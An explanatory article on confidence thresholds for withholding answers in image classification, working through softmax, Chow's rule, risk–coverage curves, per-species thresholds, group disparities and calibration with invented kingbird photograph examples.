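# Confidence thresholds for withholding an answer or flagging a poor input, shown on bird-photograph classification

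## What a bird classifier's confidence measures, and when it should withhold an answer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Developers make one by showing a neural network many labelled pictures and adjusting the network until its labels agree with the ones supplied. The photo identifier in Merlin, an app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, uses bird species as its labels. According to its page, Merlin Bird ID, the app covers over 8,000 species and gives a short list of possible matches for each picture.

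The simplest classifiers name a species for every picture, however bad. Selective classification, also known as classification with a reject option, lets the system decline to answer. Usually, the system gives no name if the probability that the classifier assigns to its first choice falls below a set level. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the level that minimises the risk of error for a given penalty for not answering. The problem of when to withhold an answer also arises with multimodal language models, which take images and text, answer in words, and underlie many AI assistants.

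### From a photograph to a probability

A photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers, the strength of red, green and blue at each point. The network passes them through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score for each species on its list. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, negative ones included, and on its own it means very little. A function called softmax turns the whole set into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, adds up the results, and divides each result by the total. For a list of K species with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of species i is

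p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

The probabilities are all positive and sum to one. The top-choice confidence is the probability of the highest-ranked species. The sample code for *birdclass na*, an open-source classifier of North American birds, applies softmax to the logits and prints the name of the species with the largest probability, whether that probability is 0.99 or 0.09.

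Four kingbirds, flycatchers of the genus *Tyrannus*, make a good test. The Cornell Lab's All About Birds guide compares them in *Couch's Kingbird Similar Species Comparison*. Western Kingbirds have white outer tail feathers. Cassin's Kingbirds have a white moustache, a white-tipped tail, and a darker gray head and breast than Couch's. Couch's and Tropical Kingbirds lack these white tail markings and look very similar.

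In an invented example, a classifier that lists only these four species receives two photographs. Photograph A is a sharp image of a Western Kingbird in flight with its tail spread. Photograph B shows a perched bird with a bright yellow belly and a plain, notched tail.

| Species | A: logit | A: e^logit | A: probability | B: logit | B: e^logit | B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 5 | 148.41 | 0.969 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.064 |
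| Cassin's | 1 | 2.72 | 0.018 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.071 |
| Couch's | 0 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.475 |
| Tropical | 0 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.389 |
| Total | | 153.13 | 1 | | 15.54 | 1 |

The top-choice confidence is 0.97 for photograph A and 0.48 for photograph B because the gaps between logits differ. In A, the top logit is 4 higher than the second, which makes the top species e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the runner-up. In B, the gap is 0.2, so Couch's Kingbird is only about 1.2 times as probable as Tropical Kingbird.

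Suppose the system has a threshold of 0.7 and abstains, or withholds its answer, when its confidence is below that level. It answers "Western Kingbird" for photograph A and gives no species name for photograph B. Softmax does not determine what the threshold should be. Google Cloud's *Interpret prediction results from image classification models* leaves the choice to the customer, who moves a slider and watches the results change.

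### Shares of a fixed list

The 0.97 for photograph A is the classifier's probability that the bird is a Western Kingbird, assuming it belongs to one of the four listed species. Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among those four, so the score doesn't account for the possibility that the bird is some other species.

Subtracting 10 from every logit of photograph A gives −5, −9, −10 and −10, but the probabilities do not change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a network gave low scores to every species on its list, the probabilities would not show it.

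Changing the list of species can also change the confidence. If Tropical Kingbird is deleted from the classifier's output and the other three logits for photograph B stay the same, Couch's Kingbird gets 7.39 out of 9.49, and the top-choice confidence rises from 0.48 to 0.78. That passes the threshold, so the system answers "Couch's Kingbird". The confidence rose because the list no longer includes the rival that kept it down, although the photograph is no better. If the bird was a Tropical Kingbird, the system now gives a wrong answer where it had been right to withhold one.

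Real lists have gaps of this kind. *Towards Combined Open Set Recognition and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Fine-grained Classification* (Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas, 2021) cites an estimate of more than 18,000 bird species, many still undiscovered, and notes that even on a local list most species have few photographs to train on. Developers therefore train on the species they have enough pictures of. iNaturalist is a website where volunteers upload and identify photographs of wild organisms. The model it used before September 2022 listed the curassow genus *Mitu* but none of its four species, because none had enough photographs (iNaturalist, *A new computer vision model including 4,717 new taxa*, 2022). Lists grow with new releases but stay fixed between them. iNaturalist (2026), for example, announced an update with over 1,300 new taxa on May 20, 2026.

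A classifier whose labels are all bird species also can't answer "not a bird". Given a photograph of a squirrel, softmax still divides all the probability among birds. A developer can add a class for such pictures, but the instructions for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, call for a set of training images for each new label. A model can also look for birds before naming the species. According to eBird's *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media*, Merlin's model searches a photograph for birds, draws a box around each one, and gives every box a species and a score. If a model like this finds nothing to box, the photograph may not contain a bird.

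### Four pictures without a species name

A classifier for these kingbirds should withhold the species name in at least four situations, and a photographer would want a different message in each.

A low-quality input is a photograph that shows too little of the bird to answer the question asked, because of blur, distance, darkness or an obstructed view. For example, a Western Kingbird on a distant wire at dusk might appear only as a yellowish smudge. The species is on the classifier's list, but the photograph doesn't show the white in the tail that would have identified it. The same photograph may still be good enough to tell that the subject is a bird. The useful reply is to ask for another photograph and flag this one, which means marking it for attention with a stated reason such as "too blurred". A new photograph isn't always necessary. eBird, the Cornell Lab's database of bird sightings,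 advises Merlin users who get poor suggestions to check the place and date and to crop the picture, ideally so that the entire bird fills the frame.

A sharp photo doesn't solve the problem if the species look alike. All About Birds' *Couch's Kingbird* describes Couch's as having a slightly greener back and generally a shorter bill than Tropical, but recommends telling the two apart by their calls. People have the same trouble in the field. For Macaulay Library's *Tropical/Couch's Kingbird*, a record in the Cornell Lab's archive of bird photographs and recordings, the observer watched one bird for about half an hour and noted its large bill, dark mask and notched tail without white. The observer then played recordings to provoke a call, but the bird stayed silent, and the record is still filed under both names.

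For a photograph like that, the useful reply is the genus, "a kingbird", or, better still, the two likeliest species. Birders do this all the time. eBird accepts "slashes" for a bird that must be one of two species and "spuhs" (from "sp.") for one known only to genus or some other broad group. Such an answer gives much more information than withholding one. In photograph B, Couch's and Tropical together account for 0.86 of the probability, so the classifier's uncertainty is almost entirely about which of the two it is.

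Predicting whether another photograph would help is harder. A head-on portrait can hide the tail that separates Western from Cassin's Kingbirds, and a picture from behind would show it. Even Couch's and Tropical Kingbirds can sometimes be told apart in good photographs. In a note in the Macaulay Library, one observer thought in the field that a silent bird looked more like Couch's, but then found in the photographs the wing formula (the relative lengths of the flight feathers) typical of Tropical. So it seems best to call a particular photograph unanswerable, rather than a pair of species, meaning that the species cannot be determined from that photograph for whatever reason. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) includes a collection of unanswerable photographs for testing AI models, in which kingbirds are the third most common genus, with 179 images.

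A sharp photograph of a Gray Kingbird poses a different problem. An expert could identify the bird at once, but a classifier can't name it correctly if its list has only four kingbird species and Gray Kingbird isn't one of them. Lawrence and colleagues count thirteen species in the genus, so nine are missing from the list. The useful reply is that the bird belongs to a species the system doesn't cover. Asking for a sharper picture would waste the photographer's time, and a wrong name might lead them to dismiss the rarest bird of the day as a common one.

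Finally, the picture may show something other than a bird, such as a squirrel on the feeder or a dead leaf, and the classifier should then reply that there is no bird. People who deploy a bird classifier cannot rule out such pictures because, as Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas remark, they often have little control over whether users give it pictures of birds.

The Gray Kingbird and the squirrel are both outside the domain, meaning that neither is on the classifier's list. Papers use the terms "out-of-distribution" and "open-set" inconsistently for such cases. In Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas's strict usage, out-of-distribution detection is meant to reject invalid inputs such as the squirrel, while open-set recognition is meant to notice valid but unknown classes such as the Gray Kingbird.

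The top-choice confidence is not enough to tell which of these situations has arisen. The 0.48 for photograph B came from an invented bird that resembles two species, but a blurred Western Kingbird or the leaf could produce the same figure. A picture that calls for abstention may also get a high figure, since neural networks often give high confidence to pictures unrelated to their task.

### Measuring what a threshold does

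Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a system receives 200 photographs, names a species for 150 and gets 9 of those wrong, its coverage is 75% and its selective risk is 6%. Neither number means much without the other. Unanswered photographs do not count as errors, so a system that answers one easy photograph and refuses the rest can have a selective risk of zero.

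*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) formalizes this by pairing a classifier f with a selection function g, where g(x) is 1 if the system answers input x and 0 if it abstains. With a threshold, g(x) is 1 when the top-choice confidence reaches that threshold. Coverage is the average value of g(x), and selective risk is the average loss over the inputs with g(x) = 1. The loss can weight some mistakes more heavily than others. If every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right one as 0, selective risk is what *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the selective error rate, which the example above uses.

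To choose a threshold, a developer needs labelled photographs that were not used in training, because a network tends to be more confident and more accurate on pictures it was trained on. These photographs are called a validation set, and the developer also uses them to correct the confidence figures.

Calibration and ranking are easy to confuse. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right, so that about 80% of the answers given at 0.80 confidence are correct. It ranks well if correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A classifier that reports 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.95 whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, since none of its answers at 0.95 are correct. Its ranking is still perfect, and a threshold of 0.97 would remove every error. If a classifier instead reports 0.80 for every picture and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly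 calibrated, but a threshold is useless because any level would either accept all of its answers or withhold them all.

AUROC is a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that the score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 50% is no better than guessing. The groups may be correct and wrong answers, or pictures of listed birds and pictures outside the domain. A score that separates one pair well may do badly on another.

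A threshold is only useful if confidence ranks pictures well. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) points out that if difficult and unfamiliar pictures get lower confidence, raising the threshold should push the selective risk towards zero. In its example on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a suitable threshold left about 90% of the images with an answer, and all of those answers were right. However, digits are easy to classify, and the test contained only digits.

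Bird photographs are a harder case, partly because kingbirds resemble each other more than a 3 resembles a 7, and partly because a photograph can show something the model never learned to classify. Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas reviewed work on the reject option and found that it tested models only on the classes they had learned. Such a test can show whether a threshold withholds an answer for the blurred Western Kingbird. But it includes no Gray Kingbird or squirrel, so a low selective risk on it doesn't show how the threshold handles either. How well can one threshold handle all four situations?

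## Setting the threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to put a cost on each outcome. Suppose that a right name costs nothing, a wrong name costs 5, and withholding costs 1. If the classifier's first choice has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 5 × (1 − p). At p = 0.9 that comes to 0.5, which is less than the cost of withholding. At p = 0.6 it comes to 2, which is more. The two options cost the same when 5 × (1 − p) = 1, so the system should answer only when p exceeds 0.8. In general,

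threshold = 1 − (cost of withholding ÷ cost of a wrong name)

Chow's rule, published in 1970, sets the threshold based only on how bad a wrong name is relative to a withheld answer. If a wrong name is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 0.95, and if it is twice as bad, the threshold is 0.5. With four species on the list, the top choice's confidence is always at least 0.25, so a threshold of 0.25 or lower never withholds an answer.

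*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule in a form that allows some mistakes to carry a larger penalty than others. For each possible answer, the system multiplies the probability of each mistake by its penalty and adds up the results. It then chooses the answer with the lowest total, but withholds it if that total is higher than the penalty for withholding. In photograph B, Couch's Kingbird had a probability of 0.475 and Tropical Kingbird 0.389. If every mistake has a penalty of 5, answering "Couch's Kingbird" has an expected penalty of 2.6, and the system should withhold. If confusing these two lookalikes has a penalty of only 0.5, the expected penalty falls to 0.389 × 0.5 + 0.135 × 5, or 0.87, and the system should answer. The top-choice confidence is the same in both cases, so a fixed threshold on it is the best policy only if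 all mistakes have the same penalty.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If a classifier reports 0.85 for answers that are right only 70% of the time, each of those answers has an expected loss of 1.5, and a threshold of 0.8 accepts them all. Franc and colleagues assume in their proof that the true probabilities are known, but a real system has to use the network's estimates. Fixed losses are also a simplification, because withholding an answer does little harm while the bird is still on the feeder and a lot once it has flown. The rule also assumes that the true species is on the list.

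### A validation set of 1,000 photographs

A developer can also try several thresholds on labelled photographs and add up the costs for each. In this invented example, the validation set has 1,000 photographs and the costs are 5 and 1, as before.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost of wrong names | Cost of withholding | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
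| None | 1,000 | 150 | 100% | 15% | 750 | 0 | 750 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 90 | 90% | 10% | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| 0.8 | 750 | 30 | 75% | 4% | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 550 | 8 | 55% | 1.5% | 40 | 450 | 490 |

Of the four thresholds, the one from Chow's rule, 0.8, gives the lowest total penalty. The classifier misnames 60 of the 150 photographs with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.8. Withholding those 150 answers removes a penalty of 300 for wrong names and adds one of 150 for withheld answers. Between 0.8 and 0.95, the classifier misnames only 22 of 200 photographs, so withholding those answers removes a penalty of 110 but adds one of 200.

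The rule and the table give the same threshold because the confidences in this example are roughly calibrated. For instance, 60% of the answers with confidence between 0.5 and 0.8 are right. With badly calibrated confidences, the best threshold might have been 0.9 or 0.99, but a developer could still have found it using a table like this one. So a developer with a good validation set doesn't strictly need the formula.

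Withholding also discards many correct answers. At a threshold of 0.8, the system withholds 250 names, 130 of which would have been right.

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. For this classifier, the right-hand end of the curve is at 100% coverage and 15% risk. As coverage falls, risk drops steeply to 10% at 90% coverage and 4% at 75%, then more slowly to 1.5% at 55%. Giving up the first 25 points of coverage lowers the risk by 11 points, while giving up the next 20 lowers it by only 2.5. If confidence were unrelated to whether answers were right, the curve would be a flat line at 15%.

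The best possible curve comes from a score that puts every right answer above every wrong one. With 850 right answers available, such a score would have no errors at all up to 85% coverage. At 90% it would have to let in 50 wrong answers, for a risk of 5.6%. The real classifier's risk at that coverage is 10%, so the gap is 4.4 points. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, derive an upper limit for this gap as a sum of five terms:

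- noise that no classifier could remove, such as a silent Couch's Kingbird that shows none of the marks separating it from a Tropical;
- the limits of the network itself, which may be too simple to learn the differences;
- ranking errors, where wrong answers get higher confidence than right ones;
- chance variation from a small validation set;
- leftover problems, such as imperfect training or a change in the kind of pictures that users send.

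In their experiments, the first two can account for a substantial part of the gap. Recalibrating the confidence figures to match the true frequencies usually doesn't help much, since it rarely changes how the pictures rank by confidence. A developer who wants a better risk–coverage curve therefore usually needs to train the classifier better or use a different score.

### Fixing the error or the coverage instead

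The harms of wrong and withheld answers are often hard to quantify. Franc and colleagues point out that the two may not even be measured in the same units. For example, a wrong answer might create a false record of a rare bird, while a withheld one might annoy a photographer. A developer who can't weigh these harms against each other has two other options.

One way to set the threshold is to choose a maximum selective risk and answer as many photographs as possible within it. In the example, a maximum of 5% gives a threshold of 0.8, the lowest of the three that stays within the limit. Another way is to fix the coverage and make as few errors as possible. If volunteers have time to check 100 out of every 1,000 photographs, the system must answer the other 900, which gives a threshold of 0.5 and a selective risk of 10%. This threshold is the confidence below which a tenth of the photographs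 in the validation set fall.

Franc and colleagues prove that both options, like Chow's, lead to a policy of answering when the expected loss is below some level and withholding when it is above, with only the level differing. Photographs exactly at that level may require a random choice between answering and withholding, but this rarely matters when the scores vary continuously. So if the score ranks the pictures well, every point on the risk–coverage curve is the right choice for some tolerated error, some coverage and some ratio of costs.

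The threshold for a tolerated error of 10% can be well below 0.9, because the tolerated error is an average over all the answers, and the many near-certain ones offset some doubtful ones. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 already meets the 10% limit. A photographer whose picture scored 0.55 still gets an answer, which has close to an even chance of being wrong. If that seems unacceptable, the developer should set a limit for each answer instead, as Chow's rule does.

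Fixing the coverage is the easier of the two to get right. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, which compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, set thresholds this way, measured the coverage on new data, and found that large shortfalls were rare. On tasks with more than two classes, the coverage from plain thresholding of the top-choice confidence never fell more than two percentage points below its target. But fixing the coverage doesn't limit the error. If the pictures get harder, a system that must answer 90% of them will answer more of them wrongly.

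### An error limit that holds with a stated probability

The 4% selective risk in the example was measured on 1,000 photographs, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different figure. A developer who promises an error below 5% needs to know how much worse the true rate could be. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gives a procedure for this, which takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a set of m labelled photographs, a target error and a small probability of failure, δ.

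1. Sort the photographs by confidence and put the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the photographs above the threshold, n, and the wrong answers among them, k.
3. Find an upper limit for the true error rate, b, from n and k.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more photographs. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Halve the remaining range and repeat, about log₂ m times in all.

The limit b in the third step is the error rate at which k or fewer mistakes in n answers would be so lucky that it happens only with probability δ. It solves the equation

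Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j photographs out of n. Because the procedure looks at several thresholds, it has several chances to be fooled by luck. It therefore divides δ by the number of rounds.

With 1,000 photographs there are ten rounds, so a total δ of 5% allows 0.5% for each. At a threshold of 0.8, with 30 wrong out of 750, the observed error is 4%, but the limit b is about 6.2%. This exceeds the 5% target, so the procedure has to raise the threshold. At 0.95, with 8 wrong out of 550, b is about 3.3%, well within the target. The final threshold would be between these two, and the system would lose some coverage only because the validation set is limited.

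The problem is much worse with 100 photographs. If the proportions stay the same, the threshold of 0.8 leaves 3 wrong answers out of 75, and b is about 13%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 isn't enough, because b would still be 8.6% even if all 55 remaining answers were right. For the procedure to accept a target of 5%, the classifier would need 97 right answers and no wrong ones, which few classifiers would achieve.

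*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* shows the same effect with larger sets and a δ of 0.1%. For a 2% error target on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 categories, the procedure used about 5,000 images and chose a threshold with an observed error of 1.19%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, it used about 25,000 images and could allow an observed error of 1.61%. Error on new images stayed within the 2% target at both thresholds, but coverage was only about 21% on CIFAR-100 and 23% on ImageNet. Coverage was much higher on CIFAR-10, an easier task with ten categories, where the procedure could guarantee an error of at most 1% while answering 78% of the images.

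The guarantee holds only if future pictures come from the same source as the validation set. The search can also end without finding a threshold that meets the target. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* ran the procedure with 16 methods, again with a δ of 0.1%. At the strictest targets, the best methods had an average error of about a third of the target, but the worst had nearly three times the target. One likely reason for the excess is that the procedure guarantees only the error limit it returns, which can be far above the target when a score ranks the pictures badly.

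### Which score to compare with the threshold

The top-choice confidence isn't the only possible score. Another is the margin, the probability of the first choice minus that of the second. A third is the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the whole list:

H = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

The entropy is zero when one species has all the probability. With four species, it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when each has a probability of one quarter. Higher entropy means more doubt, so the system withholds its answer when the entropy is above a threshold.

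The table below gives all three scores for photographs A and B. It also includes an invented photograph C, which shows a blurred bird and has probabilities of 0.48, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17.

| Photograph | Top-choice confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sharp Western Kingbird | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| B: Couch's or Tropical | 0.48 | 0.09 | 1.57 |
| C: blurred bird | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.82 |

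All three scores put A first, but they disagree about the other two. The top-choice confidence treats B and C alike. The margin is lower for B, where two species are nearly tied, and the entropy is higher for C, where the doubt extends to every species. (With only two species on the list, the three scores always give the same order.)

If the probabilities are calibrated and all mistakes are equally bad, the top-choice confidence is the right score to use, because the chance of a wrong answer is one minus that confidence. It is 52% for both B and C, however the rest of the probability is divided. The other two scores can do better only when the probabilities are off or some mistakes matter more than others. They may also help decide what to tell the photographer, since a small margin suggests a pair of lookalikes. They need separate tests on photographs from which nobody could identify the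 bird.

The evidence mostly favours the simple score, top-choice confidence. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* compared it with a method that runs each picture through the network many times, with random parts of the network switched off, and measures how much the result varies. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the error was 10% with top-choice confidence and more than 20% with the other method. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* compared entropy with average top-choice confidence on ensembles, which are groups of networks trained from different random starting points. Ensembles that used average confidence ranked first for error at every coverage level. Those that used entropy did significantly worse than the leaders in at least one comparison, although they were better at rejecting images of pure noise. The benchmark didn't include the margin.

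### Networks trained to withhold

All of these scores come from a network trained to classify every picture. Training a network to also learn when to withhold an answer might give better results. SelectiveNet, a 2019 design, does this with a shared body and three outputs. The first output names the class, and the second gives a score for whether to answer. Training rewards the network for being right on the pictures it accepts and adds a penalty if coverage falls below the developer's target. The third output has to classify every picture, so that the shared body doesn't learn only from the easy ones. Other designs add an "abstain" class and use its probability as the score.

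This extra work brought little benefit in the benchmark. On tasks with more than two classes, the top-choice confidence from a single ordinary network came second only to the ensembles. At 70% coverage, its error was about 13% of the error from always naming the most common class, compared with 12% for the ensembles. At each coverage level, at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from the top one. SelectiveNet wasn't always among them, and it must be retrained for each new target coverage. The benchmark's ensembles used ten networks and took about ten times as long to run as a single one.

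Researchers have more recently looked for ways to improve the ranking with less computation. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, reports state-of-the-art results from combining the predictions of copies saved during a single training run, without changing the network's design. The thesis's analysis of the gap to a perfect ranking suggests why such methods might work: combining several predictions can change the order of the pictures, which rescaling one set of confidences usually can't do. For a bird classifier, a threshold on the top-choice confidence still seems a sensible starting point, with an ensemble if enough computing power is available.

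### One threshold or one per species

A classifier may be nearly always right about Western Kingbirds at a confidence of 0.7 and often wrong about Couch's Kingbirds at 0.9. With one threshold for both, the system has to either withhold correct answers for Western Kingbirds or give wrong ones for Couch's. The alternative is to set a threshold for each species and apply the one for the species the classifier names.

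Villon, Mouillot and colleagues (2020) tested this on fish in *A new method to control error rates in automated species identification*. They filmed coral reefs around Mayotte, in the western Indian Ocean, and trained a network on 69,169 images of 20 species from 130 of the videos. They used 6,320 images to set the thresholds and another 13,232 to test them, all from videos shot on other days and at other sites. Without thresholds, the network got 78% of the test images right, but accuracy ranged from 54% for its worst species to 99% for its best. It often gave wrong answers scores above 0.9.

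Scores for correct identifications also varied greatly by species. For *Abudefduf vaigiensis*, 95% of them scored at least 0.9999, while for *Chromis ternatensis* the same percentage scored at least 0.87. A single threshold strict enough for *A. vaigiensis* would have discarded many correct identifications of *C. ternatensis*.

Villon and colleagues set the thresholds for three purposes. The table gives the average results when they chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, which makes the method look slightly better than it would on new images.

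| Purpose | Right | Unsure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Keep every right answer possible, then cut errors | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| Keep errors below 5% per species where possible | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Cut errors as far as possible | 68% | 30% | 2% |

The first purpose suits a search for an invasive species, where a missed fish is worse than a false alarm. The last suits a small survey with plenty of experts to check the low-confidence images. When Villon and colleagues set and tested the thresholds on separate videos, the strictest version cut errors from 22% to 2.98%. These figures are shares of all images, so the error rate among images that received an answer is somewhat higher.

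This is a large improvement, but separate thresholds may not have caused it. For the strictest purpose, all 20 thresholds lay between 0.9986 and 0.9998, so a single threshold of about 0.999 might have done nearly as well. Villon and colleagues also tried different values for a single threshold, and at 0.999 the errors fell to 0.9%, but the share of right answers dropped to about 61%. They didn't compare the two approaches at the same coverage. The case for separate thresholds is stronger for the most lenient purpose, where they ranged from 0.33 to 0.9997.

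Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, more directly compared a single threshold of 0.5 with separate thresholds for each class. They set each class's threshold so that no more than about half of the withheld answers would have been right, with some allowance for chance. On a set of aircraft photographs, where many of the types look alike, the classifier answered 83.5% of the images with the single threshold and was right on 96.3% of those. With separate thresholds, it answered 84.4% and was right on 98.3%. On ImageNet, one of their settings raised accuracy on the answered images less, from 91.7% to 92.1%, at similar coverage. But they seem to have tested the thresholds on the same images they used to set them, and they also corrected the confidences class by class, so the true benefit of separate thresholds may be smaller.

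On CINIC-10, a collection with separate test images, the accuracy fell only from 93.4% on the validation images to 93.2% on the test images. But CINIC-10 had 90,000 validation images for ten classes, or 9,000 per class, and few bird species will have nearly that many spare labelled photographs. In the videos that Villon and colleagues used to set thresholds, the rarest fish had 41 images. Even if a classifier got all 41 right, its true error rate could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence.

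Separate thresholds make sense for common species with hundreds of validation photographs, particularly if the confidence is much more reliable for some species than for others. For a rare species, a threshold shared with the rest of the genus is probably safer than one that depends on chance results from a few pictures. Separate thresholds can also make sense when some errors do more harm than others. A false report of a rare bird may waste a lot of people's time, and under Chow's rule that species should then have a higher threshold, even if the confidences are perfectly calibrated.

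### When withholding helps on average and harms a group

Selective risk can fall overall while rising for one group of photographs. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues looked for this in five collections of images and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). One collection, Waterbirds, has 11,788 photographs to be classified as waterbirds or landbirds. Each background shows water or land and usually matches the bird. A network can therefore do well on average by relying on the background, but it will then misclassify a duck in a field.

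A threshold can make matters worse for that duck. In an invented example of 1,000 photographs, the background fits the bird in 900 and is misleading in 100.

| Background | No threshold | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the bird | 900 answered, 5% wrong | 720 answered, 1.25% wrong |
| Misleading | 100 answered, 40% wrong | 50 answered, 50% wrong |
| All photographs | 1,000 answered, 8.5% wrong | 770 answered, 4.4% wrong |

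The threshold nearly halves the overall error rate. But in photographs with misleading backgrounds, the network's confidence is highest when it relies on the background and misclassifies the bird. When it classifies such a bird correctly, the bird and the background favor different classes, so its confidence is moderate. The threshold therefore removes many of these correct answers and keeps the confident mistakes.

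Jones and colleagues found that average accuracy rose on all five collections as the system withheld more answers, but results for the group with the lowest accuracy varied. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs to be classified by hair colour, that group's accuracy fell steadily. In Waterbirds, it rose a little at some thresholds and fell at others. In a collection of sentence pairs, it rose slowly, from 65% to 75% when the system withheld half of its answers, while the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

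Jones and colleagues also explain the pattern mathematically. They give each answer a number whose size is the confidence, with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A threshold removes the answers closest to zero on both sides. Suppose the numbers for a group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred at +1, 84% of the answers are right, and removing everything between −1 and +1 raises this to 96%. If it is centred at −0.5, only 31% are right at first, and the same threshold lowers this to 18%, because it removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. They prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, the outcome depends only on whether more than half of the answers were right before the threshold was applied. This fits CelebA, where the worst group started below 50%. The worst group in Waterbirds started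 above 50%, but its curve was lopsided, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Separate thresholds for each species wouldn't solve this. The classifier labels the duck in the field a landbird, so the system applies the landbird threshold, which the developer set mostly on real landbirds with matching backgrounds.

Rare classes can also get fewer answers. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* looked at seven two-class datasets in which the smaller class made up at most a quarter of the data. When the systems answered 70% of the cases, 11 of the 18 methods cut that class's share of the answered cases to less than half its original level. If the same happens with birds, a survey that uses only the answered photographs will undercount its rarest species, even if every name is right.

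As a remedy, Jones and colleagues tried improving the classifier before adding a threshold, by training networks to reduce the error of the worst group instead of the average error. Withholding answers then improved every group's accuracy at close to the rate an even-handed system would achieve, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds. This training needs a group label for every training picture, such as whether the background is water or land, and bird collections often lack such labels. Labeling only the validation set takes much less work, and it lets the developer draw a separate risk–coverage curve for each group and check whether any group's error rate on the answered pictures rises as more answers are withheld.

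## Checking that 80% confidence means right 80% of the time

A threshold of 0.8 from Chow's rule works as intended only if answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. To check this, a developer has to group many photographs with similar confidence and count how many the classifier identified correctly, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

### Reliability diagrams

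A reliability diagram plots this count at every level of confidence. To draw one, the developer runs the classifier on the validation set and sorts the photographs into ranges of top-choice confidence, called bins. Each bin becomes one point, with its mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy, the share of answers that were right, on the vertical axis. If the confidences are perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal. The classifier is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it.

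Here are the figures for an invented classifier and 1,000 photographs.

| Confidence | Photographs | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of photographs × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | 100 | 0.45 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 100 | 0.62 | 52 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 150 | 0.78 | 93 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.024 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 200 | 0.90 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
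| Above 0.95 | 450 | 0.98 | 414 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.027 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 739 | | | 0.106 |

The last column adds up to the expected calibration error, the usual one-number summary of the diagram:

ECE = Σ (over bins b) (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of photographs in bin b and N is the total. The 200 photographs in the fourth bin have a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70. The gap is 0.20, and they make up a fifth of the set, so they add 0.04. Over all the bins, the confidence is off by about 11 percentage points on average.

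The formula ignores the direction of each gap. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) also uses a signed version, the miscalibration score, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. The two scores are equal in the table because every bin is overconfident. But if the bins holding half the photographs were overconfident by 0.1 and the other bins were underconfident by 0.1, the signed score would be zero and the ECE would be 0.1. It makes sense to report both scores along with the diagram.

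A developer setting a threshold should also look at the bins on either side of it. This classifier's confidence is off by 0.106 on average, but around 0.9 it is 0.20 too high, so a threshold there would let through far more wrong names than expected.

### Bins and rare species

The ECE depends on how the developer draws the bins. Suppose that 100 photographs have a confidence of 0.85 and 75 of the answers are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.95 and all the answers are right. In separate bins, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, which gives an ECE of 0.075. If one bin holds all 200 photographs, the mean confidence is 0.90 and the accuracy is 0.875, so the ECE drops to 0.025. It drops because the first group's overconfidence and the second group's underconfidence partly cancel.

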